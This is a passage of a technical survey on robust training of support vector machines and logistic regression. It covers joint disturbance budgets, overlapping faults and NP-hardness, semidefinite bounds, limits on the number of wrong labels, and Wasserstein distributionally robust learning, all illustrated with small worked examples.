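The coefficient c_k is the most total damage the adversary can do at k points, relative to the most it can do at one. For k ≥ 1, it is 1 under a shared limit, √k under a limit on squares, and k under separate limits. Under a limit of K disturbed points, which Ben-Tal and colleagues call a K-error model, it is the smaller of k and K. The next table applies the formula to the five points, with w = 1, b = 0 and a limit of 1 in each case. The largest entry in each of the last four columns is the worst loss.

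| k | Sum of the k largest 1 − m_i | Shared limit | Limit on squares | At most two points | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.1 | **3.1** | 3.51 | **4.1** | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.9 | **3.63** | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | **5.3** |
| 5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 2.04 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

The formula holds whether or not the data are separable. Under a shared limit, it gives the hinge loss plus the penalty when the data are not separable, and the smaller worst case described earlier when they are.

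The derivation in the book contains two misprints. The general formula subtracts r_i from 1, although r_i already stands for 1 − m_i. In the final program for the SVM, k runs up to the number of features, but it should run up to the number of training points.

Ben-Tal and colleagues note that Caramanis and co-authors, and Bertsimas and Fertis, independently developed a theory that recovers some of these results.

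The choice of joint limit makes no difference if the trainer requires every point to stay on the correct side under every allowed disturbance. Each point's constraint then depends only on how far that point can move, which is at most 1 in all four columns of the table. Ben-Tal and colleagues show that the classifier tolerating the largest disturbance depends on φ but not on ψ. Joint limits matter only when training adds up the losses of different points.

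The same book describes a way to avoid choosing a radius. The trainer sets a rate α and requires the loss to be at most τ on the recorded data and at most τ + α‖Δ‖ when the data are off by any matrix Δ. If ‖Δ‖ is the largest singular value of Δ and only the features are disturbed, this is equivalent to requiring hinge loss ≤ τ on the recorded data and √m‖w‖ ≤ α, so the size of w is constrained instead of penalized. For five points and w = 1, the loss rises by at most 2.24 per unit of disturbance.

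### A budget for each group

Data often come from several sources, such as laboratories or user accounts. The trainer can then group the points by source and give each group j its own limit c_j on total disturbance, so that an error at one source does not reduce the disturbance allowed at another. Putting all the points in one group gives the shared limit, and putting each of the m points in its own group gives separate limits.

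The uncertainty set is a product over groups, so the worst total loss is the sum of the groups' worst losses. Within each group, the adversary still gives that group's whole budget to a single point.

Suppose one laboratory measured the points at 2.5 and 1.2, another measured the other three, and each laboratory's errors total at most 1. With w = 1 and b = 0, the first laboratory's errors can add at most 0.8 to the loss and the second's at most 1, so the worst loss is 3.9. A single shared limit would have to be 2 to cover the same errors, which raises the worst loss to 4.1. Separate limits of 1 on each point raise it to 5.3.

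The training problem is the Γ-point program with Γ = 1 in each group. It minimizes Σ_i s_i + Σ_j q_j, where s_i and q_j are nonnegative, s_i ≥ 1 − m_i, and s_i + q_j ≥ 1 − m_i + c_j‖w‖∗ for every point i in group j. With a single group, this solves the shared-limit problem exactly, whether or not the data are separable.

If every group has a point with a score of at most 1, the budgets add exactly (c_1 + c_2 + …)‖w‖∗ to the loss, as in an SVM whose penalty coefficient is the sum of the budgets. The data as a whole can be non-separable without meeting this condition. In the example, both of the first laboratory's points have scores above 1, so the worst loss is 3.9 rather than 4.1. Dividing a fixed total among groups therefore changes the result only when every point in at least one group has a score above 1.

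### Faults that affect many points

Under all the limits so far, the adversary can move each point in its own direction. Real faults often move many points in fixed proportions, as when one instrument drifts. Ben-Tal and colleagues describe this with L patterns. Each pattern has a direction in feature space and a list of how strongly it moves each point. The total disturbance is the sum of the patterns, weighted by unknown coefficients ζ_1, …, ζ_L. The common drift in the 22-point example has a single pattern. The loss is convex in its coefficient, so it is enough to check the largest positive and largest negative drift.

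With two overlapping faults, the worst case is already less obvious. Suppose the first fault shifts all five points by ζ_1 and the second shifts only the points recorded at 1.2 and −0.4 by a further ζ_2. For w = 1 and b = 0, the total loss on the shifted data is:

| | ζ_2 = −1 | ζ_2 = 0 | ζ_2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ζ_1 = −1 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| ζ_1 = 0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| ζ_1 = 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

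If the absolute values of the coefficients may add up to at most 1, the worst case has one fault at full strength and the other at zero, giving a loss of 3.3. With L patterns, only 2L cases need checking, one for each pattern in each direction. Training is then a linear program that minimizes the largest of 2L ordinary hinge losses.

If each coefficient can be anything from −1 to 1, the worst loss is 4.3, with both coefficients at −1. The second fault alone causes the largest loss when its coefficient is 1, but combining each fault's individual worst value gives a loss of only 3.1, less than the first fault can cause by itself. In general, one has to consider combinations, and L faults have 2^L of them, which is more than a billion for 30 faults. Under a Euclidean limit, ζ_1² + ζ_2² ≤ 1, the worst loss is 3.54, and any point on the circle could in principle be the worst.

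Methods other than checking every combination may exist, but Ben-Tal and colleagues state that computing the worst hinge loss is NP-hard under both the coordinatewise and the Euclidean limit. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2011), in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*, call a problem tractable if a known algorithm solves it in time at most polynomial in the input size, and intractable if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would imply P = NP, which most computer scientists consider false.

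Ardestani-Jaafari and Delage prove a closely related hardness result using 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of clauses, each with three alternatives. They turn each variable into a disturbance between 0 and 1, and each clause into a term that is the largest of three linear expressions. The terms can add up to the number of clauses only if a single assignment satisfies all the clauses.

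The worst total hinge loss is also hard to compute, even though each hinge loss is the larger of only two expressions. Computing it would solve a well-known NP-hard problem, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each node gets a fault with a coefficient ζ between −1 and 1, and each link between nodes a and b gets two training points with margin scores of exactly 1. The faults change one score by ζ_a − ζ_b and the other by ζ_b − ζ_a. The two hinge losses then add up to |ζ_a − ζ_b|, which is 2 if the coefficients are at opposite extremes and 0 if they are at the same one. The worst total loss is therefore twice the largest possible number of links between the groups, so a method that always computed it quickly would also solve the network problem quickly.

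The problem is hard because the faults overlap, not because there are many points. A limit on squares is also Euclidean, but it lets the adversary choose each point's error to suit that point. Here, a coefficient that harms one point may help another. The problem is hard in general, but some cases are easier. If there are only a few faults, a computer can check every combination. If no two faults affect the same point and each coefficient has its own limit, it can treat each fault separately.

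### Semidefinite upper bounds

When the exact worst case cannot be computed efficiently, a trainer can minimize an upper bound on it. The guarantee remains valid, but the method may be more conservative than necessary. Ben-Tal and colleagues derive such a bound using semidefinite programming, which extends linear programming by allowing constraints that require a matrix to have no negative eigenvalues.

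For the Euclidean limit, the first step uses the fact that max(a, 0) is the largest value of va for v between 0 and 1. The worst loss is then the maximum of

Σ_i v_i(1 − m_i) + ‖z(v)‖

over all v_i between 0 and 1. Each entry of z(v) is the most that one pattern, at full strength, can add to the losses of the points weighted by v. The norm makes this maximization hard, so the second step replaces it with something larger but simpler. For any λ > 0, ‖z‖ is at most λ/2 + ‖z‖²/(2λ), with equality when λ = ‖z‖.

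The third step deals with the condition that v_i lies between 0 and 1, which is the same as v_i² − v_i ≤ 0. Suppose we find a number τ and multipliers μ_i ≥ 0 for which

Σ_i v_i(1 − m_i) + λ/2 + ‖z(v)‖²/(2λ) ≤ τ + Σ_i μ_i(v_i² − v_i)

for every real vector v. When all v_i are between 0 and 1, the last sum is zero or negative, so τ is an upper bound on the worst loss. The difference between the two sides is a quadratic function of v. It is never negative exactly when a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so a semidefinite program can choose w, b, λ, the μ_i and τ together to make the bound as small as possible. For coordinatewise limits, each pattern gets its own λ.

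The linear term in the published matrices should contain 1 − m_i + μ_i, but the book misprints μ_i as 1. In an implementation with this misprint, large multipliers could push the "bound" almost to zero for any data.

The correct bound can be loose even in simple cases. With only the point at 2.5, w = 1, b = 0 and a single fault that can move the point by up to 1, the score cannot fall below 1.5. The true worst loss is therefore zero, but the semidefinite bound is 1/6. For the hinge loss, Ben-Tal and colleagues prove that the bound is never below the true worst loss, but they do not prove that it is close to it.

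Ardestani-Jaafari and Delage derive similar bounds by a different method. They write the adversary's problem as an integer program, in which yes-or-no variables indicate which linear piece of each term is active. Letting these variables take fractional values gives a linear program whose value is an upper bound, and adding semidefinite conditions tightens it. In tests on 100 random problems of each size, the bounds became looser as the problems grew. The semidefinite bound was clearly tighter than the linear ones but took more computation. Solving the exact integer program with 64 terms and 64 disturbances took more than a day. The test problems were artificial, so the bounds may be looser or tighter in classification.

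### Adding the worst disturbances one at a time

It's also possible to solve the problem exactly without listing every disturbance in advance. Gorissen and den Hertog describe an iterative method that Bienstock and Özbay developed for inventory problems. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. Train on the recorded data alone.
2. Find the worst disturbance for the resulting classifier and add it to a list.
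3. Train again, minimizing the largest loss over the recorded data and all the disturbances on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the worst loss found in step 2 is no higher than the loss in the latest training.

The training loss is always a lower bound on the lowest achievable worst loss, because the list leaves out some disturbances. The worst loss of any classifier the method finds is an upper bound. For the two overlapping faults with coefficients between −1 and 1, the first round gives w = 5/7 and b = 1/7, with a lower bound of 2.07 and an upper bound of 3.5. The method ends at about w = 0.43 and b = 0.03, where the worst loss is 3.25.

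Bienstock and Özbay needed about four rounds on average, even for inventory problems with 150 periods. Gorissen and den Hertog often needed more in their own examples, and they suspect that the special structure of the inventory problem explains the difference. The computing time for each round also depends on step 2. Sorting is enough for a limit on squares or on the number of disturbed points, but overlapping faults may require solving an integer program in every round.

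Researchers in two-stage optimization call essentially the same procedure column-and-constraint generation. In the first stage, the trainer chooses w and b. In the second, after the disturbance is known, the loss variables take their values. For each disturbance on the list, the procedure adds a separate copy of the loss variables (the columns) and the conditions they must satisfy (the constraints). This avoids the mistake of using one set of loss variables for all disturbances.

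Lefebvre, Schmidt and Thürauf (2023), in *Column Generation in Column-and-Constraint Generation for Adjustable Robust Optimization*, credit the algorithm to Zeng and Zhao. They report that it scales well in practice when all second-stage variables are continuous, as the loss variables of an SVM are, but soon runs into difficulty when some must be whole numbers. Two-stage linear problems with continuous variables are still strongly NP-hard, even if uncertainty appears only on the right-hand sides of the constraints, as *A Note on Piecewise Affine Decision Rules* (2024) recalls. In an SVM, the uncertain features also multiply the weights.

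Nejati uses column-and-constraint generation to solve the two-stage SVM with a "global" uncertainty set mentioned earlier. A 2025 conference abstract reports speed improvements of up to a factor of two and stronger robustness than traditional approaches on several benchmark data sets. These results cover both the feature method and a separate method for label errors, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the global set. The abstract also does not define that set, which could be a cap on the total disturbance, where sorting finds the worst case, or could contain overlapping faults, where each round of the algorithm may be hard to solve.

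*Adjustable robust optimization approach for SVM under uncertainty* (Hooshmand, Seilsepour and MirHassani, 2025) also lets some variables adjust to the disturbance of the features. It treats training as a three-level problem and solves it with decomposition algorithms, which split a large problem into smaller ones.

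## Limiting the number of wrong labels

The sets described so far treat every recorded label as correct, but labels can be wrong too. Medical tests misdiagnose people, and survey respondents misreport drug use or vaccination. A programming error can also assign wrong labels during data preparation (Blanco, Japón and Puerto, 2020). *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) cites a finding by Zhang and Yang that linear SVMs perform significantly worse when only 5% of the labels are flipped.

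If the label of point i is wrong, correcting it changes the sign of the point's margin score m_i, so the loss is max(1 + m_i, 0) instead of max(1 − m_i, 0).

### Why label errors need a joint limit

Suppose any label may be wrong, whether or not others are. The adversary then picks the worse label for every point, so point i has loss 1 + |m_i|. The total loss is lowest when every score is zero, so training returns w = 0 and b = 0. The recorded labels don't affect this result, because |m_i| is the same for both labels. If the trainer suspects only certain labels, separate limits amount to ignoring those labels and pulling the scores of those points toward zero.

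To learn anything from labels that may all be suspect, the trainer has to limit how many are wrong at once. Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, allow at most Γ wrong labels. As *Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) restates it, their set is

{(Δ_1, …, Δ_m) : every Δ_i is 0 or 1, and Δ_1 + … + Δ_m ≤ Γ},

where Δ_i = 1 means that label i is wrong. The correct label is then y_i(1 − 2Δ_i).

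Γ must be well below m/2, where m is the number of points. If the adversary can flip half the labels or more, it can always make the margin scores add up to zero or less. The total hinge loss is then at least m, so no classifier can have a lower worst-case loss than w = 0, b = 0, whose loss is exactly m.

### The mixed-integer formulation

For a given w and b, let h_i = max(1 − m_i, 0) be the loss with the recorded label and g_i = max(1 + m_i, 0) the loss with the opposite label. The adversary flips the Γ labels with the largest increases g_i − h_i, leaving out any that would lower the loss. As with a limit on the number of disturbed points, a variable q and one extra variable r_i per point remove the need for sorting. Bertsimas and colleagues minimize

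Σ_i (h_i + r_i) + Γq

subject to r_i + q ≥ g_i − h_i, r_i ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0.

In an ordinary SVM, minimization pushes each loss variable down to the true loss. Here h_i also appears with a minus sign in a constraint, so a value above the true loss would make that constraint easier to satisfy. The formulation therefore uses binary variables to hold h_i and g_i at their exact values. For h_i, a binary variable u_i and a large constant M give the conditions

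h_i ≤ 1 − m_i + M(1 − u_i) and h_i ≤ Mu_i.

The value of h_i can be at most 1 − m_i when u_i = 1 and must be zero when u_i = 0. A second binary variable restricts g_i in the same way. A data set of 1,000 points thus needs 2,000 binary variables, and the time to solve such a program can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

### A linear program without binary variables

The binary variables are unnecessary for the hinge loss, because setting h_i above the true loss never improves the objective. Any excess in h_i adds the same amount to the objective, and r_i can fall by no more than that.

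When Γ is a whole number, allowing fractional flips does not change the adversary's maximum, so for fixed w and b the adversary's problem can be written as a linear program. Its dual minimizes Γq + Σ_i r_i under the constraints on r_i and q given above.

Now let s_i = h_i + r_i. At the minimum, s_i is the larger of h_i and g_i − q, which is the largest of 0, 1 − m_i and 1 + m_i − q. (The remaining candidate, −q, is never positive.) Robust training is therefore to minimize

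Σ_i s_i + Γq

subject to s_i ≥ 1 − m_i, s_i + q ≥ 1 + m_i, s_i ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0.

The program is linear in w, b, s and q. It is the same size as the program for at most Γ disturbed points, except that it doesn't need the norm because the features are exact. It is valid whether or not the data are separable.

For the five points with w = 1, b = 0 and Γ = 1, the adversary flips the label of the point at 2.5, which raises its loss from 0 to 3.5 and the total loss from 2.1 to 5.6. In the program, setting q = 3 gives s_i = 0.5 for that point, 1.5 for the point at −0.5, 0.6 for the point at −0.4 and zero for the other two, so the objective is 2.6 + 3 = 5.6.

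This exact program does not seem to appear in the literature, but a similar one does. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues let an adversary both move points and flip labels, counting each flip as a distance of κ and limiting the average distance per point to ρ. For the hinge loss, they minimize λρ plus the average of the s_i, subject to s_i ≥ 0, s_i ≥ 1 − m_i, s_i ≥ 1 + m_i − κλ and ‖w‖∗ ≤ λ. This becomes the program above if we set q = κλ and Γ = mρ/κ, multiply the objective by m, and drop the condition on ‖w‖∗, which covers errors in the features.

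Logistic regression is simpler still, since flipping a label raises the loss by exactly m_i. The worst loss is the ordinary loss plus the sum of the Γ largest positive margin scores. On the five points with Γ = 1, this is 2.01 + 2.5 = 4.51. *Robust Binary and Multinomial Logit Models for Classification with Data Uncertainties* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the same limit to predict which of two or more options people choose, such as how they travel. It also avoids binary variables by allowing fractional flips, and shows that a larger Γ shrinks the weights.

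However, their printed program has a sign error. The constraint for the recorded choice contains log P, where P is the model's probability for that choice, but it should contain −log P. If the only data point has two options with probability 0.5 each, the loss is 0.69 with or without a flip, but the printed program gives 2.08 when Γ = 1.

### Label errors and feature errors strike different points

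The next table shows how much a single error can add to each point's loss, again with w = 1 and b = 0.

| Recorded x | Label | Margin score | Added by a feature error of up to 1 | Added by a flipped label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | +1 | 2.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 1.2 | +1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| −1.6 | −1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| −0.4 | −1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |

A flipped label does the most damage at the point with the largest margin, even though a large margin protects against feature errors. Flipping a label has the same effect on the loss as moving the point to its mirror image across the boundary, a distance of 5 for the point at 2.5. That move would use up a shared disturbance limit of 5, but every flip counts the same under a limit on the number of wrong labels, however far the point is from the boundary.

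This makes the worst case a questionable model of real mistakes. People are more likely to mislabel borderline items than obvious ones, and a mislabeled point often has a negative score. The point at −0.5 might be an example. The adversary never flips its label, because that would lower the loss. If errors are purely accidental, the program protects mainly against mistakes at the points whose recorded labels look most credible.

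### How confident points can control training

Points well beyond the margin affect the solution of the label program, although they don't affect that of an ordinary SVM. Minimizing the hinge loss alone gives w = 5/7 and b = 1/7, with a threshold at −0.2 and a worst loss of 5 when one label may be wrong. That is no better than w = 0 and b = 0. The linear program for Γ = 1 gives w = 0.49 and b = −0.22, with a worst loss of 4.68. Its threshold is at 0.45, midway between the two most extreme points, 2.5 and −1.6. At any other threshold, one of these points would have a larger margin score, and flipping its label would increase the loss more.

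Moving the +1 point from 2.5 to 5 would make robust training with Γ = 1 return w = 0 and b = 0, even though the move would seem to strengthen the evidence that large values mean +1. The same happens at any position beyond 3.8, because flipping the label of such a distant point would add more loss than any positive weight could remove on the other points. The ordinary hinge solution would not change with this move. With Γ = 2, robust training returns w = 0 even with the original data.

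Five points are very few, and the problem is milder when no point stands out. In the earlier example with 22 points, 20 of them correctly labeled and all at 1 or −1, w = 1 remains the best choice for every Γ up to 8. Its worst-case loss is 4 + 2Γ, because each flipped label adds 2. The size of the problem depends on how much of the total margin score belongs to the few points with the largest scores. That share depends on outliers, the scale of the features, and Γ.

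If at most Γ recorded labels are wrong, the min-max solution keeps its usual guarantee, even when an attacker changed the labels before training. The guarantee does not apply to an ordinary SVM trained on those labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) studies attacks on ordinary SVMs, where the attacker changes up to L labels to make the trained SVM as inaccurate as possible. Finding the best changes requires predicting how the SVM will respond to each combination, so the paper develops approximate attacks, including one that flips clusters of labels with related effects.

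### Losses with an upper limit

Confident points dominate because the hinge loss has no maximum. The ramp loss removes this problem by capping the hinge loss, for example at 2. Another option is to count mistakes directly, which caps each point's loss at 1. (Researchers call this the 0–1 loss, though some versions also count points inside the margin.) For w = 1 and b = 0, one flipped label has these effects:

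| Loss | Recorded data | After the worst flip | Most damaging flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 2.1 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| Logistic | 2.01 | 4.51 | 2.5 |
| Ramp, capped at 2 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.5, 1.2 or −1.6 |
| Number of mistakes | 1 | 2 | Any correctly classified point |

An explicit limit Γ on the number of wrong labels serves no purpose when the loss is the number of mistakes. If a classifier makes k mistakes on the recorded labels, the adversary can raise that to k + Γ, or to m if the classifier gets fewer than Γ points right. The classifier with the fewest recorded mistakes therefore also has the best worst case. With the capped ramp loss, flipping the label of any point with a score of at least 1 adds 2 to the loss, so Γ does not affect the choice between classifiers that each have at least Γ such points.

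A bounded loss can also protect against random errors. Suppose each label is flipped independently with probability p below one half. The ramp losses for the two possible labels of a point always add up to 2, so if R is the loss with the correct label, the expected loss is

(1 − p)R + p(2 − R) = (1 − 2p)R + 2p.

The classifier with the lowest expected loss is the same with and without the label errors. For the hinge loss, the losses for the two possible labels add up to 2 only when the score m_i is between −1 and 1, and to 1 + |m_i| otherwise. Random flips therefore add a penalty on scores outside this range. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* cites a proof by Manwani and Sastry that the hinge loss is not robust to uniform label noise.

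Protection against random flips does not require a bounded loss. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015) studies the "unhinged" loss, 1 − m_i, which keeps falling as the score rises. Its values for the two labels add up to 2, so random flips do not change which classifier is best on average. But a deliberate flip adds 2m_i to the loss, which can be arbitrarily large. The same paper shows that a sufficiently strong penalty on w keeps every score between −1 and 1, where the hinge and unhinged losses are identical. A flip then adds at most 2, so a strong ordinary penalty can limit the damage from wrong labels, although it also prevents larger weights.

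### The cost of a bounded loss

Bounded losses of this kind are not convex, so a solver can get stuck at a local minimum. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) describes the ramp loss for each point as the smaller of two penalties, one proportional to the point's margin violation and the other fixed. Finding the best classifier means choosing the best combination of these penalties across all points.

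The standard exact method, due to Brooks, uses a binary variable z_i for each point and requires m_i ≥ 1 − Mz_i. Solvers find bounds for such programs by first letting z_i take fractional values. The resulting bound is very weak here, because w = 0 with every z_i = 1/M satisfies all the constraints and makes the objective nearly zero. Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* that this fractional problem is an ordinary SVM with the hinge loss.

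Choi and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 100 points, using the commercial solver Gurobi with a limit of ten minutes per problem. They allowed at most 10, 20 or 30 points to be misclassified or inside the margin. The table shows the number of problems for which Gurobi found a feasible solution.

| Features | Solved exactly, moderate overlap between classes | Solved exactly, heavy overlap |
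|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 of 43 | 3 of 30 |
| 20 | 15 of 45 | 0 of 40 |
| 30 | 4 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| 50 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

The solver needed only seconds for 100 points when the classes barely overlapped, but with 200 or more points it finished none of the problems, regardless of the overlap.

Choi and colleagues therefore propose a convex approximation that took less than a second for 100 points. In effect, it gives each point a bounded loss and uses the curvature of the penalty ‖w‖² to make the whole objective convex. With x = 1 − m_i, the loss is zero for x below 0, 2√(λd_i)x − d_ix² from x = 0 to x = √(λ/d_i), and λ for larger x. A larger d_i brings the loss closer to a count, but the penalty's curvature limits the sum of the d_i. If every point has length 1, that sum is at most the number of features. For 1,000 points and 10 features, the average d_i is therefore at most 0.01, so with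 λ = 1 a typical loss levels off only at x = 10 or beyond.

This may explain why the approximation was weakest with few features. With 10 features, its lower bound was on average between 74% and nearly 100% below the best solution Gurobi found. With 50 features, the gap was between 21% and 47%, and always smaller than the gap Gurobi could prove in ten minutes. The method can handle thousands of points in seconds, but only when there are few features.

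### Letting the trainer change the labels

Other methods use binary variables to correct labels instead of guarding against the worst errors. Blanco and colleagues let the trainer choose the classifier and which labels to change at the same time. On the five points, changing the label of the point at −0.5 from +1 to −1 makes the data separable, and w = 1.25 and b = −0.5 then gives zero loss. This approach is optimistic, as in robust statistics, whereas the linear program for Γ wrong labels is pessimistic. The correction may be right, but the zero loss is no guarantee, since the original label may have been correct.

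Researchers have recently tried to make these programs smaller. Nejati reports reformulating the label-noise problem with nearly half as many binary variables. Ahmadi and Fallahi (2026), in *Robust Support Vector Machines under Label Noise*, start from a model that has two binary variables per point and constraints with a large constant M. They write each point's multiplier in the SVM's dual problem as α_i⁺ − α_i⁻ and use one binary variable to determine which part may be positive. A positive α_i⁻ reverses the point's influence, as a changed label would. The new program doesn't need the constant M, and on sixteen data sets it ran faster than the earlier models with statistically comparable accuracy. It still has one binary variable per training point, while the linear program for the hinge loss has none.

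## Limiting how far the data distribution may move on average

If the sizes of the disturbances to m points add up to at most c, their average is at most ε = c/m. For the five points on a line with c = 1, ε is 0.2. With w = 1 and b = 0, the average hinge loss is 2.1/5 = 0.42 on the recorded data and 3.1/5 = 0.62 in the worst case.

Limiting the average disturbance makes it possible to treat the training data as a probability distribution with a mass of 1/m on each point. A disturbance moves these masses. The Wasserstein ball of radius ε around this distribution contains every distribution reachable by moving the mass an average distance of at most ε. It therefore contains every data set that a shared limit of c = mε allows. It also contains distributions that split a point's mass, for example by leaving nine tenths of it in place and moving the rest. The new distribution doesn't need to have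 m points, so it can describe any number of future items.

### Moving a little mass very far

Suppose that labels cannot change and features can take any value. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove that the worst average hinge loss over the ball is then

(1/m) Σ_i max(1 − m_i, 0) + ε‖w‖∗.

Multiplying by m gives the norm-regularized SVM with c = mε. The formula also holds for separable data, even though a shared limit on whole points can increase the loss by less than the penalty there.

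The worst case cannot be higher than this, because moving mass by a distance d raises its loss by at most d‖w‖∗, and the average distance is at most ε. To get as close to it as desired, an adversary can take a fraction γ of the mass at one point and move it by mε/γ in the most damaging direction. The average distance is still ε. Once γ is small enough for the moved mass to have a positive loss, the average loss is

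(1/m) Σ_j max(1 − m_j, 0) + ε‖w‖∗ − (γ/m) max(m_i − 1, 0).

The last term is the part of the effort that adds no loss, because the point starts beyond the margin. This term vanishes as γ shrinks, so the adversary doesn't need a point with a low score.

In the earlier example with four separable points and c = 0.5, the classifier w = 10/3, b = −4/3 has zero loss under every disturbance of whole points. The corresponding average limit is ε = 0.125. The next table shows what happens if the adversary moves only part of the mass at 1.2.

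| Fraction of the point's mass moved | Distance moved | Loss of the moved part | Average loss over all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.208 |
| 1/10 | 5 | 15 | 0.375 |
| 1/100 | 50 | 165 | 0.413 |

The average loss approaches ε‖w‖∗ = 0.417 without reaching it. The SVM solution, w = 1.25 and b = −0.5, has a worst average loss of 0.156, lower than that of any other classifier. Under the average limit, protection against disturbance is therefore enough to explain why the SVM puts its threshold midway between separable classes. But the worst case is stranger, with one item in 400 in the last row lying at −48.8 instead of 1.2.

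Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also prefer the average limit for computational reasons. They write that no efficient method is known for finding the worst case under a shared limit on whole points when the data are separable. But for a linear classifier with a convex loss, the point-by-point check described earlier is enough.

Splitting mass also makes the penalty exact for logistic regression. The slope of the logistic loss approaches 1 only far on the wrong side of the boundary, and a small mass can move that far without exceeding the limit on average movement. On the five points with w = 1, b = 0 and ε = 0.2, the worst average logistic loss is 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, compared with 0.55 if points must move whole.

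### The cost of changing a label and the range of a feature

To allow for wrong labels, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues count each changed label as a distance of κ. The constant κ is the size of feature error that they consider as implausible as a wrong label.

With w = 1, b = 0 and ε = 0.2, changing the label at 2.5 does the most damage, adding 3.5 to the loss per unit of mass. Moving mass adds 1 per unit of distance, so the adversary does better by changing labels if κ is below 3.5. If κ = 1, the budget is enough to change the label of all the mass at 2.5, and the worst average loss is 1.12. If κ = 2, it is enough for half of that mass, and the worst average loss is 0.77. If κ is 3.5 or more, the adversary gains nothing from changing labels, and the worst average loss is 0.62 again.

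The ordinary norm penalty corresponds to an infinite κ, so using it means assuming that every label is correct. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider this assumption untenable in most applications and recommend a finite κ.

Real features also have limited ranges. For example, a pixel cannot be darker than black, and a blood glucose level cannot be negative. If the feature in the four-point example must lie between −3 and 3, the adversary can no longer send mass to −48.8. Its best remaining plan is to move about 3% of all the mass from 1.2 to −3, so the worst average loss for w = 10/3 falls from 0.417 to 0.367. The same range makes no difference on the five points with w = 1, because the adversary can use the whole budget on the points at −0.5 and −0.4, whose losses rise as soon as it moves them.

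For the hinge loss, training with such ranges is still a convex problem that standard solvers can handle, with extra variables for each point and each bound. Logistic regression becomes intractable when the features are confined to a bounded set, but Luo and Mehrotra developed a decomposition algorithm for this case.

### Distances of different order

The average distance is one of a family of measures. For an order p of at least 1, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible value of

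(average of distance^p)^(1/p)

over all ways of moving the mass. Order 1 gives the average distance, and order 2 gives the root mean square. As p grows, long moves become more expensive relative to short ones. In the limit, order infinity, the distance is the farthest that any mass has to move.

A ball of order infinity with radius ε gives every point its own limit of ρ = ε. Splitting the mass at a point then has no benefit, because all of it can move to the worst position within distance ε. A ball of order 2 corresponds to the earlier limit on the sum of squares, with c = ε√m, except that it also allows splitting. For the same ε, a lower order gives a larger ball, since an average is never greater than a root mean square, which is never greater than a maximum.

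The table shows the worst cases for the five points with w = 1, b = 0 and ε = 0.2. On the recorded data, the average loss is 0.42 and the accuracy is 80%.

| Order | Quantity that may be at most 0.2 | Worst average hinge loss | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Average distance | 0.62 | 50% |
| 2 | Root mean square distance | 0.55 | 59% |
| Infinity | Largest distance | 0.50 | 80% |

The type of limit affects accuracy more than loss. With a separate limit of 0.2 on each point, no correctly classified point can reach the boundary. With the order 1 limit on average movement, the adversary can push the point at −0.4 across the boundary and has enough budget left to do the same to half of the mass at 1.2.

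An adversary who wants mistakes chooses the points nearest the boundary, and this changes the training problem. *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2020) shows that for linear classifiers it leads to the ramp loss. To see why, suppose the adversary pays a price λ per unit of distance. Pushing a point at distance d from the boundary across it then earns 1 − λd, and a point that is already on the wrong side earns 1 for free. The worst share of mistakes is λε plus the average of these earnings (counting negative ones as zero), at the value of λ that makes the sum smallest. If we scale w so that ‖w‖∗ = λ, then λd is the margin score. Training therefore minimizes

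ε‖w‖∗ + (1/m) Σ_i min(1, max(1 − m_i, 0)).

This is an SVM with each point's loss capped at 1. As with wrong labels, the cap makes the problem non-convex.

The order must also suit the loss. In regression with the squared loss, moving a fraction γ of the mass by ε/γ adds roughly ε²/γ to the average loss, up to a constant factor, which grows without limit as γ shrinks. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) therefore considers only orders of 2 or more.

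### Adversarial training as the case of order infinity

Adversarial training is the most common way to make neural networks robust. For each training example, the program searches within a distance ε for the version with the highest loss, then adjusts the network to reduce that loss. In 2017, Staib and Jegelka showed in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* that this is distributionally robust training of order infinity.

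The proof works for any network and loss. Replacing each example with its worst version moves no mass farther than ε, so the resulting distribution lies in the ball of radius ε for every order. The worst case over the ball is therefore at least as bad as the pointwise worst case, in which every example has its own limit. For order infinity, the two are equal, because no mass can move farther than ε and so none can have a higher loss than the worst version of its example.

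For finite orders, Staib and Jegelka replace the ball with a joint budget on whole examples, which requires the average of distance^p to be at most ε^p. They bound the resulting error by LD/n, where L is the steepest slope of the loss, D is the farthest any example moves, and n is the number of examples. They call this error negligible, which is reasonable if D is moderate. Under order 1 with unlimited features, D has no bound, and in the four-point example the error is the whole difference between 0 and 0.417.

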